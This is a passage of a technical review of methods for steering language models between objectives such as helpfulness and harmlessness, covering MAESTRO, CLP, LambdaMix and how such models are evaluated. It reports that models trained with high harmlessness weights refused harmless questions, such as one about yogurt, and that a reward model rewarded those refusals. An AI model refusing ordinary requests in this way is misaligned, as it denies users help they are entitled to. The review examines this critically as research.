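Suppose one response scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.3 for harmlessness, and another scores 0.5 and 0.8. The first wins when helpfulness has a weight of 0.6 or more, and the second wins at 0.5 or less, so the pair teaches the model to respond differently to different weights. If one response were better on both objectives, it would win at every weight, and the pair would teach the model nothing about following them. Lee and colleagues conclude that MO-ODPO needs a starting model whose responses already vary along both objectives. The loss also doesn't depend on the margin. The first response leads by 0.04 at a weight of 0.6 and by 0.4 at a weight of 1, but the label is the same.

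Gupta's group tested MO-ODPO with two small versions of Google's PaLM 2, on dialogue and on summaries of Reddit posts. It dominated rewarded soups, RiC and a model trained by reinforcement learning with weights in its prompt. Soups made from experts trained with online DPO, another baseline, covered a wider range and scored higher at the extremes, but had worse trade-offs in between. When Gemini 1.0 Ultra judged 1,000 responses, MO-ODPO's win rate was 3 to 15% higher than those of the baselines. The group acknowledges that stated weights can guide the outcome but don't guarantee it.

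Lee's group couldn't reproduce the spread of trade-offs on Llama 2 7B. The model gave much the same balance whatever weights it was given, even after several passes through the data. Lee's group attributed the failure to their own training setup, because they trained only a LoRA update, whereas Gupta's group trained all the parameters of a different model for longer.

### Objective weights in the parameters

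Panacea, another method from 2024, doesn't mention the weights in the prompt. It builds them into the LoRA update for each layer, which it writes as a sum of simple one-column-by-one-row matrices, each multiplied by a number called a singular value:

update = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + … + σₘuₘvₘᵀ + s(w₁p₁q₁ᵀ + … + w_K p_K q_Kᵀ)

Training learns the σ's, the scale s and all the columns and rows, and the user's objective weights supply the remaining values. The first m terms are the same for everyone, and the last K change with the weights. For two objectives, *Steerable Multi-Objective Group-Relative Preference Optimization with Jointly Trained Low-Rank Adapters* (Karouzos and Aletras, 2026) uses eight shared terms and two that depend on the weights. Training draws random objective weights, uses them to set the last K terms, and updates the model to increase the sum of the rewards weighted by them.

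*Conditional Language Policy* (Wang, Kidambi and colleagues, 2024) treats Panacea as a special case of a broader method, CLP, which doesn't require low-rank updates. CLP keeps one copy of a chosen part of the model for each objective and averages the copies in proportion to the user's weights, as rewarded soups does with whole models.

The chosen part can be the whole model, the attention layers or the last layer. The rest of the model has a single copy. Unlike rewarded soups, CLP trains the copies together. Each step draws a set of weights, averages the copies, generates a response with the averaged model, and updates all the copies according to the weighted reward minus the KL penalty. The user can also vary the strength of the penalty.

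Wang, Kidambi and colleagues give an example of why training on intermediate weights matters. A prompt has three possible responses, with rewards (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.75, 0.75). Without a KL penalty, the expert for the first objective always gives the first response, and the expert for the second always gives the second. The third is best for equal weights, but neither expert ever gives it, so combining their predictions can't produce it. With a penalty of β = 0.05 and a reference model that gives all three equally often, each expert gives the third response about 0.7% of the time. The exact formula for combining predictions would then give it about 99% of the time, but this depends on some of the experts' very small probabilities being accurate. CLP avoids the problem by training on equal weights directly.

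The CLP experiments mostly used summarization, with Google's T5 models of up to 3 billion parameters. Copying only the attention layers gave nearly the same control as copying everything and needed about 20% of the extra memory. Copying only the last layer gave poor control. CLP beat rewarded soups at intermediate weights. Soups did better when a single objective had all the weight, as expected, because a soup is then just the expert trained on that objective. A model given the weights in its prompt produced the same balance regardless of the weights at 60 million parameters, but covered a much wider range of balances at 770 million. It also took about 60,000 training steps to become controllable, compared with 10,000 for CLP.

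Whether the weights are supplied through the prompt or the parameters also affects how efficiently a model can serve many users. A model with weights in its prompt can use the same parameters for everyone, while CLP, like rewarded soups, has to average parameters separately for each balance users choose. CLP does this averaging only once per response, though, and Wang, Kidambi and colleagues found that generating a response this way takes about half as long as running two models for every token. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) adapts both kinds of conditioning to control how much risk a model takes.

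### Which weights to train on

SteerLM and RiC get their mix of requests from whatever scores the training responses happen to have. Methods that draw weights at random need a distribution, and most use the Dirichlet distribution. For two objectives, the probability density of a weight w is proportional to

w^(α₁ − 1) · (1 − w)^(α₂ − 1)

When both α's are 1, every balance is equally likely. Smaller values make lopsided weights more likely, and larger values make near-equal weights more likely. One objective has at least 90% of the weight in 41% of draws with α = (0.5, 0.5), 20% with (1, 1), and about 0.2% with (5, 5).

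The choice of α has large and inconsistent effects. In MO-ODPO's dialogue tests, low values produced a model that could be helpful or harmless but could not balance the two. On summaries, high values produced a model that struck roughly the same balance whatever the user asked for. The best settings were 1.0 for dialogue and 0.7 for summaries. Wang, Kidambi and colleagues tried 0.3, 0.5 and 1.0 and found that lower values could make models easier to control but somewhat reduce their quality. In the tests by Lee and colleagues, (5, 5) worked well for harmlessness and helpfulness but severely narrowed the range of trade-offs between humour and helpfulness, and (0.5, 0.5) restored that range.

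Lee's group proved a simple lemma about how training can favour easy weights at the expense of hard ones. Suppose 90% of the weights drawn in training are easy for the model to follow and 10% are hard. An update that raises the score by 1 point for the easy weights and lowers it by 1 point for the hard ones raises the average by 0.8, so training favours it. Developers could draw the hard weights more often if they knew which ones they were, but which weights are hard depends on the objectives and changes as the model improves.

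### MAESTRO

The method that Lee and colleagues propose, MAESTRO, adjusts the distribution during training. It trains one model, with instructions such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful" at the start of the prompt, followed by a description of each objective. The goal is

max over θ, min over α, of E_{w∼Dir(α)}[J_w(θ)]

where J_w(θ) is the model's average weighted sum of rewards when the prompt states the weights w. The model's parameters θ change to raise this score, and the Dirichlet parameters α change to lower it. Lee and colleagues call the second process the adversary. It controls a spread of weights and not just the single worst set, which could jump from one place to another between steps.

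Each round starts with eight prompts and eight sets of weights drawn from the current distribution. The model responds, and each response gets a score R, the weighted sum of its soft ranks within the batch. If b is the average of these scores, the update for each objective i is

gᵢ = average of (R − b) · (log wᵢ − mᵢ)
αᵢ ← αᵢ · exp(−η gᵢ)

Here mᵢ is the average of log wᵢ under the current distribution, equal to ψ(αᵢ) − ψ(α₁ + … + α_K), where ψ is the digamma function. The step size η is 0.1 for two objectives. If responses do badly when objective i has a high weight, αᵢ rises and training draws high weights for i more often. The model then answers 64 prompts with weights drawn from the updated distribution, and PPO trains it on the raw weighted sum.

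In a made-up example with two draws, α starts at (1, 1), where mᵢ is −1. A request with weights (0.9, 0.1) scores 0.3, and one with (0.1, 0.9) scores 0.5. Then g is about −0.11 for the first objective and 0.11 for the second, and α becomes about (1.011, 0.989). The average weight on the first objective moves only from 0.5 to about 0.506, so changing the mix much takes many rounds in the same direction. Limits of 0.001 and 100 keep each α from becoming too small or too large.

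The weights with the lowest score aren't necessarily the ones where the model has most room to improve. In the sleeping-tablet example, a perfect model's weighted sum is the larger of w and 1 − w, which is lowest at equal weights. MAESTRO would keep moving training towards the middle even though no improvement was possible there. Lee and colleagues observe that scores are much higher at the extremes than in the middle, so the adversary concentrates on the middle. This fits their results for harmlessness and helpfulness better than those for humour and helpfulness, where the fixed distribution that favoured the middle did worst. They also describe the update as a heuristic, because the soft ranks stand in for the actual rewards.

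### What MAESTRO's tests found

Lee and colleagues trained every method on Llama 2 7B, a 2023 model. The tasks were dialogue, scored for harmlessness, helpfulness and humour on the HH-RLHF and BeaverTails datasets, and Reddit summaries, scored for quality and faithfulness. They compared MAESTRO with MORLHF, rewarded soups, Bone Soup, RiC and their own implementation of Panacea, usually at eleven sets of weights. The table shows how much training each method needed and its average scores over five training runs, for harmlessness and helpfulness on BeaverTails. Higher hypervolume is better, and the lowest weighted score is a method's score at the weights where it did worst.

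| Method | GPU hours | Hypervolume, BeaverTails | Lowest weighted score, BeaverTails | Hypervolume, summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MORLHF, eleven runs | 101.94 | – | – | – |
| Rewarded soups | 18.53 | 8.79 | 0.29 | 0.92 |
| Bone Soup | at least 18.78 | 9.48 | 0.41 | 1.47 |
| RiC | 20.12 | 6.60 | 0.02 | 1.32 |
| Panacea | 20.37 | 7.72 | 0.32 | 0.79 |
| MAESTRO | 8.95 | 10.59 | 0.76 | 1.48 |

In Lee and colleagues' trade-off graphs, MAESTRO matches or exceeds MORLHF. Each MORLHF run took about 9.3 GPU hours, so training MAESTRO takes about as much compute as training for one fixed balance, and it saves compute because it only has to be trained once. On summaries, MAESTRO's lead over Bone Soup is much smaller than the variation between MAESTRO's own runs, and Bone Soup's worst result across weights was better than MAESTRO's.

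The summarization task involved little trade-off between rewards. On dialogue, the harmlessness and helpfulness reward models ranked a pair of responses the same way only 26% of the time, so improving one score usually lowered the other. On summaries, the reward models agreed about 44% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. With a different quality model for summaries, MAESTRO gave nearly identical responses at every setting, and even MORLHF's eleven models differed only slightly.

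Replacing the adversary with fixed distributions made a modest difference for harmlessness and helpfulness on HH-RLHF and a large one for humour and helpfulness. None of the three distributions worked well on both pairs of objectives. Removing the descriptions of the objectives from the prompt reduced the range at the extremes. MAESTRO outperformed Bone Soup at three learning rates. A weaker KL penalty seemed to help. An expert trains on its objective at full weight, whereas a conditioned model with two objectives trains on each at about half weight on average, so the same penalty can constrain it more. The runs with a weaker penalty also allowed larger updates, which may account for some of the gain.

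In another test, Lee and colleagues took a model trained on harmlessness and helpfulness and asked it to balance humour and helpfulness, changing only the prompt. It covered most of the range that a model trained on the new pair could, and 4 to 5 times the range of the untrained starting model. They take this as evidence that the model had learned to act on stated weights in general. Helpfulness was in both pairs, so the test is weaker than one with two new objectives would be.

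The responses were first scored with the reward models used for training, so they were also rescored with reward models that no method had trained on. MAESTRO still had the best trade-offs, while RiC's collapsed. The rescoring exposed a flaw in the harmlessness scores for HH-RLHF. At high harmlessness weights, the models refused harmless questions such as "What are some of the health benefits of yogurt?" The original reward model rewarded these refusals, while the new one penalised them.

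Given the BeaverTails prompt "What are some animals i can hunt for fun?", the MAESTRO model lists deer, ducks, elk, bears and other animals when all the weight is on helpfulness. With equal weights, it gives a similar list and adds that the hunter should check local laws and have the right licences. With all the weight on harmlessness, it refuses to answer. Helpfulness has no weight at that setting, so the refusal is not penalized for being unhelpful, even though plenty of hunting is legal.

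### Newer and larger models

Karouzos and Aletras tested conditioned models on Qwen3-4B, Qwen3.5-9B, Qwen3.6-27B and Olmo 3 7B. Their own method, LambdaMix, trains one LoRA update per objective and adds the updates to the frozen model in proportion to the user's weights:

W(w) = W₀ + c(w₁B₁A₁ + … + w_K B_K A_K)

where c is a fixed scale. The same weights combine the rewards, after separate normalisation as in GDPO. Training cycles through four settings (each extreme, an even balance and one random set of weights), but the weights start out equal for all of them and move apart as training goes on. One run used 32,000 responses, against 160,000 for five separately trained models.

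The next table gives results for Qwen3.5-9B on helpfulness and harmlessness. Each range is the difference between the highest and lowest average score as the user's weights vary. The last three rows show versions of LambdaMix trained with the blend of updates, the reward weights or both fixed at 50:50.

| Method | Hypervolume | Helpfulness range | Harmlessness range |
|---|---|---|---|
| LambdaMix | 0.874 | 1.93 | 1.98 |
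| Weights in the prompt | 0.776 | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| Fixed blend | 0.796 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Fixed reward weights | 0.814 | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| Both fixed | 0.820 | 0.12 | 0.17 |

Among the four conditioned baselines on this model, including Panacea, prompting had the widest ranges. The version of LambdaMix with everything fixed barely responds to the user's weights, yet it has a higher hypervolume than the prompted model. A high hypervolume alone is therefore poor evidence of control, because a model can have one by performing well at a single trade-off.

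On mathematics problems with formatting instructions, Qwen3.6-27B with LambdaMix rose from 47.0% to 95.3% accuracy as the weight on accuracy went from 0 to 1, while its compliance with the instructions fell from 97.8% to 74.5%. Neither trend reversed at any step. LambdaMix beat all the conditioned baselines on these two tasks for every model, but on Olmo 3 7B a method that routes each request among several experts had a higher hypervolume.

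The weak results for prompting are surprising given MAESTRO's, since MAESTRO also puts weights in the prompt. Karouzos and Aletras did not include MAESTRO in their comparison. They also trained with a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, a tenth of what Lee's group used, and with an eighth of the LoRA rank. Wang, Kidambi and colleagues had found that prompted models take longer to become controllable, so the prompted Qwen models may have needed more training.

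## Whether changing a weight changes the right thing

Suppose someone changes a chatbot's setting from 50% helpfulness and 50% honesty to 80% and 20%. A test of that setting has to check first whether the responses change, and second whether they become more helpful rather than just longer. It also has to check whether other qualities, such as formality, stay the same, and whether people find the responses more helpful when the reward model scores them that way. Most tests of adjustable models address the first two questions at best, and the usual measures can hide a failure on both.

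### What hypervolume and the inner product miss

To test an adjustable model, researchers request a range of objective weights, average the reward models' scores at each one, and plot the results. One common measure is hypervolume, the size of the region that these points dominate, down to a chosen reference point. According to *UniARM* (2026), it captures both how good the trade-offs are and how widely they spread. The other common measure, used in *PARM* (2025), is the mean inner product, taken over all the sets of weights. As Xie and colleagues note, the inner product is the weighted sum of the rewards, which is also what most of these methods maximise in training.

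The table applies both measures to three invented models. Each pair of numbers gives average helpfulness and harmlessness, and the reference point for hypervolume is (0, 0).

| Model | All weight on helpfulness | Equal weights | All weight on harmlessness | Hypervolume | Mean inner product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the weights | (0.9, 0.2) | (0.6, 0.6) | (0.2, 0.9) | 0.48 | 0.80 |
| Reverses the weights | (0.2, 0.9) | (0.6, 0.6) | (0.9, 0.2) | 0.48 | 0.33 |
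| Ignores the weights | (0.8, 0.8) | (0.8, 0.8) | (0.8, 0.8) | 0.64 | 0.80 |

Hypervolume doesn't distinguish the first model from the second because it is calculated without the user's stated weights. The inner product identifies the reversed model but gives the first and third the same score. The third would be a good chatbot, but changing the user's weights has no effect on its responses.

*APEX* (2026) adds that the choice of reference point affects how to interpret hypervolume. If the reference point moves from (0, 0) to (−1, −1), the first model scores 3.28 and the third 3.24, which reverses their order. *Panacea* (2024) also reports sparsity and spacing, which describe the gaps between points on the front. Lee and colleagues add two measures of performance at the worst-served weights.

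A more informative measure is how far each score moves as its own weight changes. Karouzos and Aletras found that average helpfulness varied by 1.93 points with their own method and by 0.30 when the weights went into the prompt. If those scores follow the Bradley–Terry formula, raters would prefer the more helpful response about 87% of the time with a gap of 1.93 and about 57% with a gap of 0.30. A reader would hardly notice the smaller gap. Min-max normalisation can hide this difference because it stretches scores that lie close together across the whole range. *Collaborative Personalized Preference Alignment for LLMs under Data Deficiency* (2026) applies it before weighting the scores.

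The scores may also come from the same reward models that trained the language model, as they do for the inner product in *ProSocialAlign* (2025). Scoring with those models can't reveal errors in them that the language model has learned to exploit. RiC's trade-offs, for instance, collapsed when Lee and colleagues rescored them with other reward models. A front can therefore look wide on a graph while users notice no change, or a different change from the one they requested.

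### Side effects in rewritten text

Chang, Schnabel and colleagues avoided reward models in *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (2025) by choosing qualities that a fixed rule can measure. They asked language models to rewrite news articles, Reddit posts, passages from novels and film and television synopses, with requests such as "make this slightly more formal". They then measured reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and word count, each on a scale from 0 to 1.

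If z₀ is the original text's position on these scales, z* the requested position and ẑ the position of the rewritten text, the steering error is the distance between z* and ẑ. Chang and colleagues split it into two parts:

miscalibration = (error along the requested direction) / (distance requested)

side effects = (error at right angles to it) / (distance actually moved)

Suppose a text starts at 0.4 for both difficulty and formality, and the user asks for a difficulty of 0.7 with no change in formality. The rewritten text scores 0.6 on both. The steering error is 0.22. The increase in difficulty was 0.1 less than the requested 0.3, so miscalibration is 0.33. Formality rose by 0.2 while the text moved 0.28 in all, so the side-effect score is 0.71.

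Chang and colleagues found a similar problem in practice. Llama 3.3 70B had a median side-effect score of 0.718, the best among the models they tested with a single attempt per request. Larger models were better at judging how far to move the requested attributes, but at most slightly better at leaving others alone. When a user asked only for harder text, Llama 3.3 also made it more formal. Its median steering error was 0.535 for requests that went against this association, such as harder but less formal text, and 0.404 for requests that followed it. Telling a smaller Llama model not to change anything else didn't solve the problem.

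Reinforcement learning helped in part. Chang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model to minimise steering error on difficulty and formality, and the average error fell from 0.300 to 0.119. The side-effect score stayed about the same, at 0.147 before training and 0.160 after. But the untrained model copied the original word for word in 13% of cases, which causes no side effects. Training also removed the gap in side effects between requests that go with the usual association and those that go against it. Chang and colleagues take this as a sign of more independent control, although the gap closed mainly because side effects on requests that go with the association rose from 0.216 to 0.322.

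These users asked for levels of an attribute, not priorities between objectives, and the models date from 2023 to 2025. The same problem could be worse for a model trained on a weighted sum, because the sum includes no penalty for changing qualities outside its objectives.

### When two objectives rise together

Some pairs of objectives may not need an adjustable balance. In *Which Objectives Need a Dial?*, Tsoi and Dönmez (2026) tested whether developers can identify these pairs before training. They paired helpfulness with every other attribute in HelpSteer, which people rated, and in UltraFeedback, which GPT-4 rated. For each pair, they used MODPO to train one 7-billion-parameter model at each of several weights.

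They tried two predictors. The first is the conflict rate, the share of response pairs, excluding ties, in which the two objectives favour different responses. The second is the correlation between ArmoRM's scores on the two objectives, measured on the reference model's single answer to each test prompt. A low conflict rate and a high correlation both suggest that one model can improve on both objectives. The last column of the table counts the weights at which the trained model did improve on both, compared with the reference model.

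| Objective paired with helpfulness | Correlation | Conflict rate | Both improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer: correctness | 0.981 | 0.027 | At all 5 weights |
| HelpSteer: coherence | 0.911 | 0.067 | At all 5 weights |
| HelpSteer: complexity | 0.095 | 0.202 | At 2 of 5 |
| HelpSteer: greater length | −0.162 | 0.226 | At 1 of 6 |
| HelpSteer: brevity | 0.162 | 0.774 | At none |
| UltraFeedback: honesty | 0.854 | 0.181 | At none |
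| UltraFeedback: instruction-following | 0.879 | 0.164 | At none |
| UltraFeedback: truthfulness | 0.810 | 0.192 | At none |

On HelpSteer, the predictions were mostly right. Correctness and helpfulness improved together at every weight, and Tsoi and Dönmez conclude that offering users a balance between the two would be "a false choice". The detailed scores support this more strongly than the table does. As the weight on helpfulness rose from 0.1 to 0.8, measured helpfulness fell from 0.702 to 0.668, so users who raised that weight would have got slightly less helpful responses. Every model still scored above the reference model's 0.621.

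The correlation of 0.981 may also overstate how closely correctness and helpfulness are related. People's ratings of the HelpSteer responses correlate at 0.853, though the two figures come from different responses. ArmoRM may be worse than people at telling a correct answer from a helpful one, as other reward models are. If so, its two scores would rise together whichever quality had improved.

Brevity traded off against helpfulness. With a weight of 0.1 on helpfulness, the average response was 41 words long and scored 0.573 for helpfulness. With a weight of 0.9, it was 275 words long and scored 0.690. Length can be measured without a reward model, but the change in helpfulness is less certain because many of ArmoRM's scores tend to rise with length.

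The predictors failed on UltraFeedback. Although the correlations were high, from 0.81 to 0.88, the second objective got worse at every weight. The trained models wrote very long, repetitive responses. One averaged 972 words per response, compared with 234 for the reference model, and 97% of its responses repeated some sequence of four tokens.

Tsoi and Dönmez therefore regenerated the responses from the same models, with a penalty on repetition and a ban on repeating any four-token sequence. The HelpSteer scores barely changed on average. The UltraFeedback scores rose by 0.137 for helpfulness and 0.125 for the second objective. Honesty and instruction-following now improved along with helpfulness at every weight, but truthfulness remained below the reference model's score. The apparent conflict therefore came at least partly from how the models generated text. ArmoRM scored both versions,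 so the experiment can't show whether the new responses were better or ArmoRM just scores repetitive text lower. ArmoRM's training data also included both datasets.

Conflict in the data doesn't fully determine the outcome either. When Tsoi and Dönmez retrained the second objective's reward model only on the conflicting pairs, instruction-following came close to trading off against helpfulness but didn't. The conflicting and non-conflicting sets differed in size and content, so the comparison is only suggestive.

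### Settings between the trained models

A family of MODPO models covers only the weights used in training. Tsoi and Dönmez compared two ways of handling a weight between them: using the nearest trained model, or averaging the LoRA updates of the two models on either side. Their objectives were helpfulness and harmlessness on a safety dataset, both scored by reward models. They also trained a model directly at each target weight. The table shows each method's average distance from the directly trained model's scores, excluding the target of 0.5.

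| Method | Gap in helpfulness | Gap in harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest of six trained models | 1.06 | 2.32 |
| Nearest of three trained models | 2.01 | 2.79 |
| Average of two neighbours, from the six | 1.11 | 1.18 |

Parameter averaging came closest overall. Between target weights of 0.1 and 0.9, the directly trained models' scores span about 5 points for helpfulness and 9.4 for harmlessness. Parameter averaging's typical error was around a fifth of the helpfulness range and an eighth of the harmlessness range. The test disadvantaged nearest-model selection because every target lay exactly halfway between two of the six weights, and ties went to the lower one. A user who asked for a 10% weight on helpfulness therefore got the model trained with no weight on it.

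The directly trained models are an unsteady standard, though. Helpfulness was 4.47 at a weight of 0.6, 3.54 at 0.7, 5.80 at 0.8 and 4.75 at 0.9. The drop of 0.93 between 0.6 and 0.7 is almost as large as the average error from parameter averaging. Tsoi and Dönmez trained each model once, so some of the errors in the table may come from variation between training runs. A user who slightly raises the weight on helpfulness could also get less helpful responses.

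### Spillover between values

Pan, Barron and colleagues (2026), in *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment*, studied side effects in activation steering, which adds a vector, called a direction, to the numbers passing through the network as it generates text, without changing the model's parameters. They used directions for four values in answers about climate change: accuracy, technology and economics, social justice, and duties to future generations.

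They steered a model towards one value at a time. A language-model judge, DeepSeek-Chat, compared each steered response with an unsteered one and decided which put more emphasis on a given value. The target effect is how often the steered response won on the requested value, and spillover is how often it won on the other three, on average. Then

net steering effect = target effect − spillover

A method that raises every value equally scores zero. Pan and colleagues found that existing methods scored between 1.5% and 5.9% on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. They attribute the low scores to overlap between the directions used to steer the model towards different values. Researchers usually find a direction by comparing the network's activity when it writes as an advocate of a value and when it writes neutrally. Much of this difference is a general shift towards giving opinions, which is the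 same for every value and accounted for 70.8% of the variance in the directions. Steering harder amplifies this shared part too.

The overlap is the dot product of two directions, each scaled to length 1. Pan and colleagues collect these numbers in a table called the Gram matrix, G. If a user's requested emphases are w, adding the directions in those proportions moves the model by Gw along them instead of by w. The remedy is to use the proportions

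α = G⁻¹w

which makes the movement G(G⁻¹w) = w, as requested. For two directions with an overlap of 0.8, a request for the first value alone would also move the model 0.8 along the second. The corrected proportions are 2.78 of the first direction and −2.22 of the second. These give a movement of 1 along the first and 0 along the second. The correction needs no training, but it is exact only at the point where the vectors enter the network, and the later layers may mix the values again.

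The correction raised the best method's net effect from 5.9% to 14.0%, mostly by lowering spillover from 49.4% to 42.9%. The target effect barely changed, going from 55.2% to 56.8%. Since 50% means no change, the uncorrected method's net effect was low in this test because it hardly raised the requested value, not because it raised the others. Spillover below 50% means that the corrected responses put less emphasis on the other values than an unsteered response would. That may be unavoidable in an answer of limited length, but it still changes values the user didn't mention, and it is scored as a success in the net steering effect.

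The gains were smaller on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, where the best corrected method reached 6.0%. The correction did worse than plain steering when a user asked for two closely related values at once. For social justice and future generations, whose directions had an overlap of 0.87, the net effect was 3.5% with the correction and 15.5% without it. Telling the model to emphasise a value did about as well as the corrected method, with a net effect of 16.9%, although the wording of the instruction made a large difference. Combining prompting with corrected steering did better than either alone.

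### Checking against people

Human ratings can supply the correct answers for a test. *Steerable Pluralism*, by Adams, Hu and colleagues, takes them from HelpSteer2 and the Moral Integrity Corpus, a set of morally loaded questions from Reddit with chatbot replies. Three annotators had labelled each reply in the corpus according to whether it agreed with rules about care, fairness, liberty, loyalty, authority and sanctity. The test sets a target level for one or more attributes, and the correct choice is the existing response whose human labels are closest to the target.

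In Adams and colleagues' method, a language model sees five similar examples with their scores, then scores every candidate response on each attribute. A fixed formula picks the response nearest to the target. With a 3-billion-parameter model, the method chose correctly 58.1% of the time on the moral questions and 59.0% on HelpSteer2, where guessing would give about 50%. With a 70-billion-parameter model, the figures were 58.9% and 68.4%. When the larger model was given the target in its prompt and chose directly, it was correct 54.8% and 57.2% of the time. Ordinary reward models did no better than chance on average, because they favoured responses with high scores even when the target was low.

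This test avoids circular scoring, but the system only has to choose between ready-made responses. A system could pass and still be unable to write a response with the requested balance. The labelers were also rating responses in general, not judging whether a system had met their own request. Adams and colleagues leave user studies to future work.

Few studies have had people evaluate steering directly. In a small one by Pan and colleagues, annotators compared 240 pairs of steered and unsteered responses without knowing which was which. The researchers excluded one annotator whose answers had almost no relation to the others', leaving four. On the requested value, annotators chose the steered response 14.9% of the time without the correction (7 of 47 pairs) and 32.7% with it (16 of 49). On the other values, they chose it 11.5% of the time without the correction and 13.6% with it. These percentages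 are lower than the judge's partly because a tie counts as not choosing the steered response.

The human results support the correction, but for a different reason than the language-model judge's ratings do. In the judge's ratings, most of the gain came from a clear fall in spillover, with little change in the requested value. The annotators instead found a clear rise in the requested value and no fall in spillover. Pan and colleagues say the human evaluation confirms that the correction behaves as claimed, which is true of the net effect but not of the reduced spillover. The annotators and the judge agreed moderately on individual pairs (κ = 0.51, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The annotators agreed somewhat less with one another (κ = 0.41), so people also often differ about which of two responses emphasises a value more.

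The other human evidence comes from the 24 crowdworkers in *Personalized Soups*, who preferred a single prompted model to the blended experts, although GPT-4 preferred the blends. In both studies, people and language models disagreed about what had worked. No participant in either study set a weight and then judged whether the responses had changed as they wanted.

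## Where the weights come from

Researchers testing an adjustable model set the objective weights themselves, usually by stepping through a grid. In ordinary use, a user can state the weights or pick from sample responses. A system can also infer the weights from the user's past choices or predict them from the prompt alone. These methods can give different weights for the same person, partly because people find stated weights hard to interpret.

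### What "70% helpful" means

*Multi-Objective Preference Optimization* (Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) asks what a request for "0.6 helpful, 0.4 safe" means. The weights could describe how much someone values each quality in general, how much safety they would give up for a more helpful answer, or the score they want on each objective. A weighted sum uses the second meaning, but it measures the trade-off in reward-model points, which mean nothing to most users.

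In decision analysis, the study of how to structure difficult choices, weights have a precise meaning. After min-max normalisation, an objective's weight is the value of moving from the worst available option to the best on that objective, compared with the same move on the others. If the range of available options on an objective changes, its weight has to change too.

Suppose someone values a point of helpfulness and a point of harmlessness equally. For one question, a chatbot's possible responses run from 2 to 9 for helpfulness and from 5 to 8 for harmlessness. These ranges span 7 and 3 points, so the correct weights are 70% for helpfulness and 30% for harmlessness. The person then asks about a riskier subject, where helpfulness still runs from 2 to 9 but harmlessness runs from 1 to 8. Both ranges now span 7 points, so the correct weights are 50% each, although the person's values haven't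 changed.

If the person leaves the setting at 70:30, the system can choose the wrong response. Response P scores 9 for helpfulness and 3 for harmlessness, and response Q scores 6 and 8. After rescaling, the totals are

P: 0.7 × 7/7 + 0.3 × 2/7 = 0.79
Q: 0.7 × 4/7 + 0.3 × 7/7 = 0.70

The system gives P, but the person would prefer Q, which is worth 14 points, while P is worth 12. With weights of 50:50, Q would score 0.79 and P would score 0.64, so the system would give Q.

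It is better to ask which improvement matters more, as analysts do in swing weighting. The analyst asks the person to imagine a response that is the worst available on both objectives, then choose which one they would rather raise to its best level. That improvement gets 100 points, and the person rates the other against it. In the first case, the person would give harmlessness about 43 points, so the other objective's weight would be 100 out of 143, or 70%.

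People don't make this adjustment well by themselves. In *Value-Focused Thinking* (1992), the decision analyst Ralph Keeney wrote that the most common critical mistake in setting priorities is to ask about importance without reference to ranges. Von Nitzsch and Weber (1993) found in *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements* that people changed their weights too little when the ranges changed. In *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models*, Fischer (1995) found that direct ratings of importance responded least to ranges, swing weights more, and explicit trade-offs most. A user who sets a slider labelled "helpfulness" is giving a direct rating of importance.

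Swing weighting is awkward for a chatbot because the range of scores changes with every prompt. Responses to a request for a pancake recipe are all about equally harmless, so harmlessness should get almost no weight there. A single percentage weight for harmlessness can't be right for both the recipe and a question about sleeping tablets, unless it stands for a fixed exchange rate between raw scores.

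### Choosing from samples

Showing people finished responses avoids some of this difficulty, because they can see what the trade-off involves. Hayes and colleagues describe a "review and adjust" arrangement in which users look at what a system does and then select a different policy if they want one. Each selection also constrains the weights. Suppose P scores 3 points higher than Q on helpfulness and 5 points lower on harmlessness. If a user who picks P is maximising a weighted sum of the raw scores, with weight w on helpfulness and 1 − w on harmlessness, then 3w must exceed 5(1 − w), so w is above 0.625. Further choices narrow the interval, although real choices are noisy and one mistaken choice can exclude the right value.

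But people may not have a fixed set of weights to discover. In *Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice* (1988), Tversky, Sattath and Slovic described two road-safety programmes. One would reduce annual deaths to 500 at a cost of $55 million, and the other to 570 for $12 million. When people had to choose, 67% picked the programme that saved more lives. Other participants saw the same figures with one missing and filled in the value that would make the programmes equally attractive. Only 4% of their answers implied a preference for the programme that saved more lives. The weight people gave to lives relative to money depended on how the question was asked.

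Lichtenstein and Slovic had found a similar reversal in 1971. People often chose the bet with the better chance of winning, yet set a higher price on the one with the bigger prize. Slovic's *The Construction of Preference* (1995) reviews such results as evidence that people partly form their preferences while answering.

Tversky and colleagues concluded that people give more weight to the more important attribute when they choose between options than when they adjust one option to match another in value. If the same is true of chatbot users, they would put more weight on their main concern when picking between sample responses than when setting a slider. Neither result is obviously the user's true weighting, so a system that collects weights also influences them.

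### Predicting weights from the prompt

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Orchestrator*, argue that users often can't tell what balance a prompt needs, for example when they ask for advice on a sensitive political topic. Their method, PRO, trains a small network to turn each prompt into a set of weights. It learns from recorded comparisons. Several reward models score the response that people preferred, and a softmax function turns those scores into target weights:

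w_k = exp(r_k/τ) / [exp(r₁/τ) + … + exp(r_K/τ)]

A small τ puts nearly all the weight on the highest score, and a large one makes the weights more equal. One version of PRO uses the predicted weights to combine the rewards during training, and the user supplies only a prompt. Another version writes the weights into the prompt, so users can state their own weights or use the network's when they have no preference.

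Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on UltraFeedback with four reward models, then had GPT-4o judge its responses. The first two columns give win rates against responses from older GPT-4 models, and the third is a score out of 10.

| Training method | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 34.0% | 48.5% | 7.71 |
| PPO with one reward | 39.5% | 55.3% | 7.81 |
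| MORLHF with equal weights | 41.4% | 44.2% | 7.20 |
| WPO, a variant of DPO | 44.1% | 62.0% | 7.81 |
| MORLHF with PRO's weights | 47.3% | 63.5% | 7.93 |

The gain over equal weights is large, particularly on Arena-Hard. However, the equal-weights model did worse than plain supervised fine-tuning on two of the three tests, so it may have been a poor baseline. PRO leads WPO, which has no separate objectives, by 1.5 points on Arena-Hard.

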